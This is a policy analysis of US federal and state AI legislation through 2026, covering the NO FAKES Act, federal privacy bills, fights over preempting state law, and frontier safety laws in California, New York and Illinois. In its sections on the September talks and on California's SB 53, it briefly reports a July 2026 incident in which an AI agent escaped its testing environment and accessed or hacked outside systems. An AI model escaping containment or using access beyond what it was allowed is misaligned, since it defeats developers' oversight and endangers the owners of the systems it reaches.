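The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act without opposition on 18 June 2026. The bill would require platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes and bar companies from offering products designed primarily to make them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Republican Maria Elvira Salazar and Democrat Madeleine Dean, who had led the Take It Down Act in the House, also led this bill, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues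 Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).

Blackburn leads the Senate bill with the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons. She represents Tennessee, where Nashville's music business is a major industry. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* quotes her saying that the bill would protect "the creative community in Tennessee and nationwide". In 2024 Tennessee's Republican-controlled legislature unanimously passed the ELVIS Act, its own protection for voices. Blackburn's concern for that law was one reason she eventually opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

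#### Does industry location predict who signs?

Party makes almost no difference to which senators sponsor NO FAKES. The eight Republican sponsors are about 15% of the Senate's Republicans, and the eight Democratic sponsors are about 17% of its Democratic caucus. This would be expected if the location of the music, film and technology industries mattered more than party.

Location is a better predictor of who sponsors the NO FAKES Act. At least three of the four senators from Tennessee and California do: Blackburn and Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, and Schiff of California, who used to represent Hollywood in the House. About one in seven of the other 96 senators does. But IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) also names sponsors from Alabama, Hawaii, Louisiana, Vermont and other states without a large entertainment industry. Membership of the Judiciary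 Committee, which handles copyright, also predicts sponsorship. At least ten of its 22 members are sponsors, compared with at most six of the other 78 senators.

The theory fits the House less well. In MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026), the head of the record industry's trade association thanks five House members by name, from Florida, Pennsylvania, Texas and Vermont. Miami, which Salazar represents, has a large Latin music business, but if it counts as a music city after the fact, so could many others.

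Silicon Valley's influence is harder to see, because sponsor lists record only supporters. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Alex Padilla of California raised concerns about the duties the bill would place on digital platforms, while Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt worried about free speech. Padilla's concern fits the interests of his state's technology companies, but those interests may not explain it. He grew up in Los Angeles, much closer to the film studios than to Google, and Schiff represents the same voters.

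Location explains even less about the bills on training data. Three of their six original Senate sponsors are Democrats and three are Republicans. Schiff and Blackburn represent states with large film or music industries, but Hawley, Blumenthal, Welch and Curtis represent Missouri, Connecticut, Vermont and Utah. Hawley and Blumenthal have criticised technology companies for years, which probably explains their bill better than any local industry does. An industry's location still predicts these positions better than party does, but party predicts them poorly.

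### How a popular privacy law keeps failing

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and both parties have written them. Kentucky's Republican-dominated legislature passed one unanimously in 2024 and a Democratic governor signed it, according to a witness in EIN Presswire's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law*.

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, wrote the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. It would have limited the data companies may collect and given people rights to see, correct and delete data held about them. In the compromise, Republicans got preemption of most state privacy laws and Democrats got a private right of action, which lets people sue a company themselves instead of waiting for a regulator. The House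 Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2.

Both votes against the bill came from California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, then the House speaker and also a Californian, objected that it would weaken her state's stronger protections, and it never got a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the bill and considered its enforcement too weak. It allowed private lawsuits, but with a delay and several limits. Osano's *SECURE Data Act federal data privacy law* incorrectly says the bill left them out and gives this as part of the reason for Cantwell's opposition.

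Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. It too would have overridden most state laws, and it would have given people a stronger right to sue. This time the House's Republican leaders objected, partly because of the lawsuits the bill would allow. The sponsors had also removed civil rights protections to win conservative votes, but they lost progressive support and didn't gain enough conservative votes to make up for it. In June the committee cancelled its vote on the bill minutes before it was due to start.

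A Democratic speaker helped stop the first bill, and Republican leaders stopped the second. Both times, the objections came largely from within the leaders' own party. A wide majority supported a privacy law in principle, but that wasn't enough to pass either bill.

#### The Republican bill of 2026

House Republicans then wrote a bill without Democrats. John Joyce of Pennsylvania led a Republican working group for 15 months and introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would broadly override state privacy laws and allow no private lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act*, the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, but would first have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation. A company that corrected the violation and promised not to repeat it would face no penalty for it.

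Both parties gave their reasons at a hearing on 3 June, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. Republican chair Gus Bilirakis complained that Americans' protection depends entirely on which state they live in. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky said America should compete with China to innovate rather than with Europe to regulate. California Democrat Kevin Mullin said the bill protected companies that profit from personal data and undermined stronger state laws.

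The argument over preemption is partly about who would gain. Jay Obernolte noted at the hearing that most states have no general privacy law, but the head of California's privacy agency warned that the bill would weaken protections for tens of millions of Americans. Both can be right, since people in states with no law would gain protection while Californians would probably lose some. The bill might also override more specialised state laws, such as Illinois's rules on fingerprints and face scans.

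Under the Illinois law, a person can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation. A company that scanned a million people's faces without permission could face claims of $1 billion, even if none of them had lost any money. Republicans fear that lawyers will look for technical violations to sue over. A Republican committee aide quoted by S&P Global said people had abused the right to sue under a pre-internet law on video rental records, stretching the law well beyond its purpose.

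Supporters of private lawsuits reply that a regulator can investigate only a few companies, and may go easy on those favored by the politicians who oversee it. Tech Policy Press' *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* argues that these lawsuits are needed more now that politics has weakened the FTC, and that earlier bipartisan bills placed limits on them specifically to address business's concerns. The SECURE Data Act's drafters have a fair answer, reported in IAPP's *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, that the states whose laws they copied mostly don't allow such lawsuits either.

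Republicans wrote the bill alone, which helped them agree among themselves but gave Democrats no reason to vote for it. CyberScoop reports that the drafters planned to ask Democrats why they couldn't support the kind of law that Democratic states had passed. Pallone objects in Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* that the bill protects "corporations and their bottom line, not people's privacy". From January, Democrats could pass their preferred version, with a federal floor and a right to sue, through the House, but they would need Republican votes in the Senate.

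### The same two disputes over AI safety

A bill can fail even when most senators accept its aim. Suppose 80 of 100 senators want independent audits of frontier models. Of these, 35 will vote for a bill only if it overrides state AI laws, 35 only if it leaves those laws alone, and ten will accept either. Each version gets 45 votes, short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, although a poll of senators would find 80% support for audits.

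Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, says large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Yet preemption was the most contested part of the draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* also quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said states had been a backstop while Congress stalled.

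Trahan has since been rewriting their FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar also included a plan to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026).

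Preemption can give authors a reason to oppose a safety bill too. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft would have left states free to enforce copyright and privacy law but would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A songwriter who uses those summaries to find out whether a company copied her work could ask her senator to vote against the bill, even if she has no opinion on AI and biological weapons.

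The parties are less predictable on private lawsuits over AI than over privacy. Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would let people sue developers and operators when AI agents hack into computer systems, according to Crowell & Moring. In an earlier survey that Toscano and Stone cite, Americans favoured letting families sue AI companies over harm to children by nine to one. That question came from a group that supports such laws, and it concerned the most sympathetic victims. It would be harder to win support for lawsuits over a missing audit, because the person suing might not have been harmed yet.

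### Has either issue become a political identity?

People can agree with their party on copyright without treating the issue as part of their identity. If it had become part of Republican identity, Republican voters would expect their senators to side with Trump on training data and would think less of those who didn't. But Blackburn kept sponsoring bills for creators after Trump's remarks, and Tennessee Republicans still nominated her for governor. She also gave her broader AI proposal a name that spells out TRUMP AMERICA AI, so she evidently thought she could defend both musicians and the president.

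Privacy is closer to becoming a matter of identity, though mainly among politicians. The SECURE Data Act had only Republican authors, and Congress repealed privacy rules for broadband companies largely along party lines in 2017. Voters might also divide by party if privacy became linked to an issue on which they already take sides. At the June hearing, Mullin's first example of data that companies can buy was whether someone had visited an abortion clinic. A Republican voter who thinks of location data as an abortion issue may respond very differently from one who thinks about car insurers tracking his driving.

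An experiment like Cohen's could vary whether a privacy bill includes a right to sue and which party's leaders endorse it. Even if voters responded much more to the endorsement than to the right to sue, researchers would need to ask whether those voters also felt colder towards people who disagreed with them about privacy before concluding that the issue had become part of their identity.

Blackburn and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the leading Republican sponsors of NO FAKES, are both leaving the Senate. If the bill fails this year, Democrats will control the committee when it returns. A shortage of Republicans willing to take over as sponsors would be the first real hint that copyright is becoming a party issue.

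## How has party alignment affected safety bills in Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models, hire auditors or report incidents, and neither chamber appears to have held a floor vote on one. Party alignment partly explains this, but the trouble began when some Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. The attempt failed because other Republicans objected, and it has complicated most federal safety bills since.

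### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, with every Democrat against it. The vote is weak evidence of what members thought about AI, because the ban filled about two pages of a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had.

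Republicans were using reconciliation to avoid a filibuster, but a ban on state laws is neither a tax nor a spending measure. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

Seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban anyway. Cruz also faced opposition from Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's law on musicians' voices. On 29 June the two agreed on a five-year pause that would exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a chatbot company could have argued in court that age checks were such a burden. Child-safety groups objected, and Blackburn abandoned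 the deal a day later.

Blackburn then proposed removing the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it; even Cruz voted to remove it. The count makes the opposition look larger than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united, four Republican defectors were enough to defeat the ban. Once Blackburn stopped supporting it, the remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular proposal that was about to lose.

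LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the moratorium as a plan to override state AI laws and replace them with "essentially nothing". The moratorium's defeat probably helped safety legislation, because Republicans who wanted a single national rule then had to offer something in return. Jay Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, backed compulsory audits a year later. But the fight also left many Democrats and campaigners suspicious of any bill containing preemption, even one with serious safety duties.

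### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly urged them on. The defence bill is must-pass, but unlike reconciliation it needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans would have needed votes from Senate Democrats, all of whom had just rejected the idea. Some Republicans sought a compromise that would leave states free to protect children or prevent fraud, but the party dropped the proposal from the bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

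On 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Bateman, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, describe it as essentially a list of tasks for federal agencies:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list the laws it considered worth challenging, and agencies would look for grants they could withhold from those states.
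- The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC would issue rules and guidance on AI disclosure and truthfulness, in the hope of superseding state laws on the same subjects.
- The White House would draft legislation for Congress.

A state law stays in force until the state changes it, a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. A court can block it only if it violates a federal law or constitutional rule. Congress had passed no AI safety law, so state rules for frontier developers had little to conflict with. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC tried to get around this in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt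 state law.

The threat of a lawsuit can still lead a state to weaken a law, even if no court strikes it down. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had ruled. However, Colorado had already delayed the act and started amending it when Trump signed his order, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

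Leicht thought the order could either push Congress to act or harden the opponents of preemption, who might be happy to wait until after the midterms. He thought the second outcome more likely because Republicans had no suitable bill for enacting preemption. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that the proposals the White House published for Congress in March 2026 would leave states in control of child protection, fraud, consumer protection and zoning. That was a considerable retreat from the ten-year ban, but Leicht's prediction still held up rather well.

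### The safety bills of 2026

Most of the leading proposals have sponsors from both parties, which shows that Republicans and Democrats are willing to work together on safety. They differ much more on how the proposed federal rules would affect state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Developers must take part in a federal programme that tests advanced AI | No override | Introduced September 2025; no floor vote |
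| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and two other Republicans; Lori Trahan and two other Democrats | Published safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, released in June |
| FRONTIER Act | The same six members | Similar duties, which increase with the developer's size, plus emergency orders to stop a dangerous model | Overrides new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
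| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the homeland security secretary may order them to | No override reported | No floor vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | A kill switch in every advanced model sold, under the company's control | No override reported | Rand Paul blocked it in September |
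| Senate talks | John Thune and Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Reports on catastrophic risks; testing in dispute | Would block state laws on certain catastrophic risks | Stalled before introduction |
| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Enforceable federal standards, audits before release, incident reports | Probably a floor, as in most Democratic proposals | Framework, not yet a bill |
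| CLAIM Act | Trahan (Democrat) | Developers are liable if their AI does something that would be illegal for a person | Leaves state law in place | Discussion draft |

The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would be part of the Energy Department, and a developer that deployed an advanced system without taking part could be fined at least $1 million a day. Cantwell would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop the safety standards. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline for another House bill.

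#### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The June draft contains the most detailed duties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to explain publicly how they judge whether a model poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. Twice a year, an outside auditor, hired by the developer but licensed by a federal centre, would check whether the developer was following its own framework and whether the framework was good enough.

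Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. A year of maximum fines could ruin a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold, but Google could easily afford it.

In exchange, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how AI models are developed, but they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the bill's text does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The federal centre's authority would also end after three years, so Congress would have to renegotiate that authority and the limits on states at about the same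 time.

Few people liked this bargain. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes objections from industry, civil society and labour. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. The technology trade group NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". LawAI thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent start.

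The sponsors moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act, which followed a draft in June. They introduced the act on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers, but only in three areas. It would not preempt state rules for people who use AI, state protections for minors or states' own purchasing. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that supports compulsory audits, called the act the strongest safety proposal so far. She had been worried about the June draft and said the narrower preemption was one reason she changed her mind.

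After the election, Trahan went further with a November revision that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues report that it would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. The revision should please Democrats, but it creates a new legal problem because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. That would be hard if, for example, a state required one audit a year and published the results, while the federal law required two and kept the results confidential.

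It also puts Obernolte's support at risk. In July, Trahan needed a version that Republican leaders might bring to the floor. Democrats are about to control the floor, so she can now write a bill closer to what her own party wants. But the bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Obernolte is one of the few Republicans who could help her find them.

### The September talks

The summer's security incidents gave the bills' supporters concrete examples. In July, an advanced AI system escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. When Republican Erin Houchin introduced the FRONTIER Act, she said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She defined the problem as secrecy, as Idaho's Republicans had successfully done in 2019.

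More disclosures followed, and in September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", Ya Libnan reported. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do to computer networks. Lieu promoted his kill-switch bill, and Obernolte and Trahan promoted theirs. Solender notes that Congress has often cooperated after a crisis, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021 and 2022. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because those laws followed a pandemic, an attack on the Capitol and, in the case of gun safety, a school massacre, whereas the AI incidents hadn't killed anyone.

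The talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar looked the most promising, because Thune leads the Senate and Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns.

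The plan under discussion was quite strong. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, though the decision could be challenged in federal court. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors.

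Thune described a much weaker bill on 23 September. Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, reports that it would make companies report serious risks and plan how to address them, but let them choose whether to have their models tested before release. The negotiators may have dropped the stronger powers, or Reuters' unnamed sources may have described powers that only some negotiators wanted.

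According to Thune, Democrats objected mainly because they wanted the tests to be compulsory and because Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to make binding rules. The dispute over testing follows the pattern Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where legislators agreed on a problem but disagreed about which policy tool to use.

In the dispute over rule-making, senators' long-standing views about government seem to explain their positions better than party loyalty does. Thune, a Republican, worried about making the executive too powerful, even though the power would have gone to Trump's commerce secretary. Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted to strengthen that department despite Trump's control of it.

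Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated and that a committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day.

### What stopped the bills?

Party alignment can stop a bill in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

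The majority party's control of the agenda mattered in the House. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the chamber wouldn't act on AI before a six-week recess. Basu reports that he also said he would recall members for a vote "if we had the solution", but by then the FRONTIER Act had been available for seven weeks. Agenda control is a poor explanation in the Senate, because the majority leader was trying to pass his own bill.

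The president's opposition probably did more damage. In mid-September Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said that existing law gave the government enough power. That made a yes vote riskier for Republicans and compromise less attractive to Democrats, who would anger unions and campaigners if they accepted preemption to win Republican votes, and would get nothing in return if Trump vetoed the bill. But Thune had spoken to Trump privately and thought he was "not really dug in" against guardrails. A party leader has reasons to say this about his president, but Thune presumably wouldn't have kept negotiating if he had thought a veto was certain.

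Preemption of state laws is the best-documented obstacle. Steinhauser and others openly opposed a bill over preemption while praising its safety provisions. Preemption also divides Republicans. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) contrasts House leaders who favour broad limits on state AI laws with Republicans who defend states' rights. It also quotes Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who credits Texas, Florida and Utah with holding technology companies to account while Congress did nothing. A safety bill can therefore lose votes in both parties if it overrides state laws, and may lose Republicans who want a national standard if it doesn't.

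There is less evidence that sponsors held back for fear of rewarding the other side. WYSO reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber. Some may not have wanted to hand Republicans an achievement weeks before an election, but they could also expect better terms in January, which would have been reason enough to wait.

Kennedy's bill is a counterexample to all of these explanations. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his kill-switch requirement by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection was enough to block the bill that day without any action by Democrats. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a bipartisan committee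 to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

#### Were there simpler reasons?

Paul's objection suggests that safety bills may fail because they are hard to write. A loose definition could catch ordinary software, and Reuters couldn't establish which precautions the Senate negotiators would count as "reasonable". But the FRONTIER Act addresses Paul's worry by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, and American courts routinely decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. The drafting problems are real, but they don't explain why Congress hasn't voted on the bills that address them.

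The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that large technology firms were increasingly asking Congress for a single national standard. Yet companies that wanted the 2025 moratorium lost badly, and by September 2026 leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly supporting independent checks on AI development. Groups outside industry also lobbied. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Lobbyists may well have weakened particular clauses, and companies may say different things in private, but the public record doesn't show that lobbying stopped the September talks.

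Lack of time explains much of what happened that month. When Reuters reported on the talks, the House had only one week in session left before the election and the Senate about three. Even senators who agreed on everything would have struggled to get a new bill through both chambers in that time. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut".

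But members came back in November, and Cruz's committee doesn't appear to have voted on a safety bill then either. During the same weeks, both chambers passed the energy permitting bill, and Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Leaders had little time, but they could find it for bills that already had enough support. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers still hadn't settled which safety measures they wanted or whether to override state laws.

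Most likely, the talks ran out of time in September and lost their urgency in November. By then Democrats could expect to write the next bill, and Republicans could expect Trump to veto one they disliked. The parties might have been able to negotiate their disagreements over testing and preemption if both had thought that a deal would become law and that waiting would leave them worse off.

### What could pass from January?

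Democrats will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz all keep their seats, and all have supported some kind of federal action on dangerous AI, but they differ on what kind. Hawley wants compulsory federal evaluation, Kennedy wants a switch that companies control, and Thune wants voluntary testing and limited executive power. All four might accept a duty to report serious risks and incidents, but Cantwell's enforceable standards would probably lose Thune's vote, and perhaps Cruz's.

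Cantwell, who thought the September talks too weak, is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, which would give her more influence over the next bill. In the House, Jeffries has to decide whether to create a select committee on AI. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against it because it would take work away from their own committees. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, could help sponsors find allies, but a caucus can't send a bill to the floor.

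Democrats can investigate without Republican help. National Law Review reports that House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore the request for now, but from January committees can subpoena their documents and executives, and Trump can't veto a subpoena. A subpoena mostly reveals what has already happened, though, and can't require every developer to hire an auditor before its next release.

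Any such requirement will probably need Trump's signature, because Congress seems unable to override his veto while Thune opposes compulsory testing. Basu expected the stalemate to last until early 2029 whoever won Congress. Purser is more hopeful and told AP she sees "real dealmaking potential", partly because states are passing their own laws.

Democrats' best chance of getting Trump to sign a safety bill may be to write parts of his September accord into law. He has already endorsed outside auditors, and the accord states that legislation might make sense. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though its main requests, such as protecting children and containing electricity costs, have little to do with auditing models. The White House has most persistently sought preemption of state laws.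 Democrats could offer a narrow version in exchange for mandatory audits, which is roughly the bargain in the July version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan is now rewriting. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that because state laws differ, preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits.

If Trump won't sign a separate bill, sponsors could try to add a federal audit requirement to the annual defence bill. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so the requirement might not become law until the end of 2027.

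## Does party control explain which states pass safety laws?

Party control partly explains which states pass safety laws. By July 2026, only California, New York and Illinois had comprehensive safety laws for frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Democrats hold the governorship and the legislature in all three. But a Democratic governor vetoed California's first and strongest bill, most Republican legislators in Illinois voted for that state's law, and a Republican's bill in Utah was moving ahead until the White House objected.

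### California's Democratic veto

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California's Senate in 2024. The bill covered companies that spent $100 million to train a model or $10 million to modify one. It would have required them to test whether the model could enable serious harm, such as an attack on infrastructure (CalMatters, 2024), and to publish their safety protocols (ABC News, *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*). The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and the Assembly 48 to 15. Democrats held 62 of the 80 Assembly seats, so at least 14 of them did not vote for it.

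Other Democrats publicly opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Eight California Democrats in the House, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They thought the science of testing models was too immature and feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who had just endorsed Trump for president, supported it.

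Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, part of which appears in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone. But he wanted any rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection probably wasn't decisive, because the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest models.

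Party control alone doesn't determine which states pass safety laws. SB 1047 did not become law even though Democrats controlled California's legislature and governorship. Democrats disagreed about how seriously to take the AI industry's objections, and several of the bill's opponents in Congress represented areas where the industry is based. Location can't explain the whole split either, since Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, who opposed it, both represented San Francisco.

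### The weaker bill that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based much of a new bill, SB 53, on their report. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what these companies must do:

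- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments
- tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The committee calls the law's approach "very light-touch", because each company writes its own plan and the law sets no standard for what the plan must achieve.

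Wiener had to make large concessions to reduce opposition. He removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold above the original $100 million. He also narrowed the definition of an incident, so that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. An event like that might not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe.

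Senate support for California's SB 53 fell as the bill changed. The Senate first voted for it 37 to 0 in May 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and a floor analysis lists all ten Republican senators among the yes votes (California Legislature, 2025). At that stage, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. By September it also required disclosures from developers, and the Senate approved the final text 29 to 8.

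The Senate had 30 Democrats, so the September total is consistent with a nearly party-line vote but doesn't prove there was one. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists at least two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, among the 59.

Party control can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because the governor, the sponsor and the majority party were the same for both bills. SB 53 was weaker and faced less opposition from industry. Anthropic supported it, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says most major developers either backed it or stayed neutral, though some trade groups still opposed it. It's impossible to tell whether Newsom signed because the bill required less or because fewer companies opposed it.

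### New York and Illinois

New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, also weakened a bill from her own party. The RAISE Act, sponsored in the state Assembly by Alex Bores, would originally have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December 2025, Hochul got legislators to agree to replace much of the text with language from SB 53 and to cut the fines by 90%. The original votes on the bill are therefore a poor guide to support for the final law, which takes effect in January 2027.

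MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in two large states might be harder to challenge on preemption grounds. In July 2026, SB 315 made Illinois the third large state with a matching law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
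| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. However, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state.

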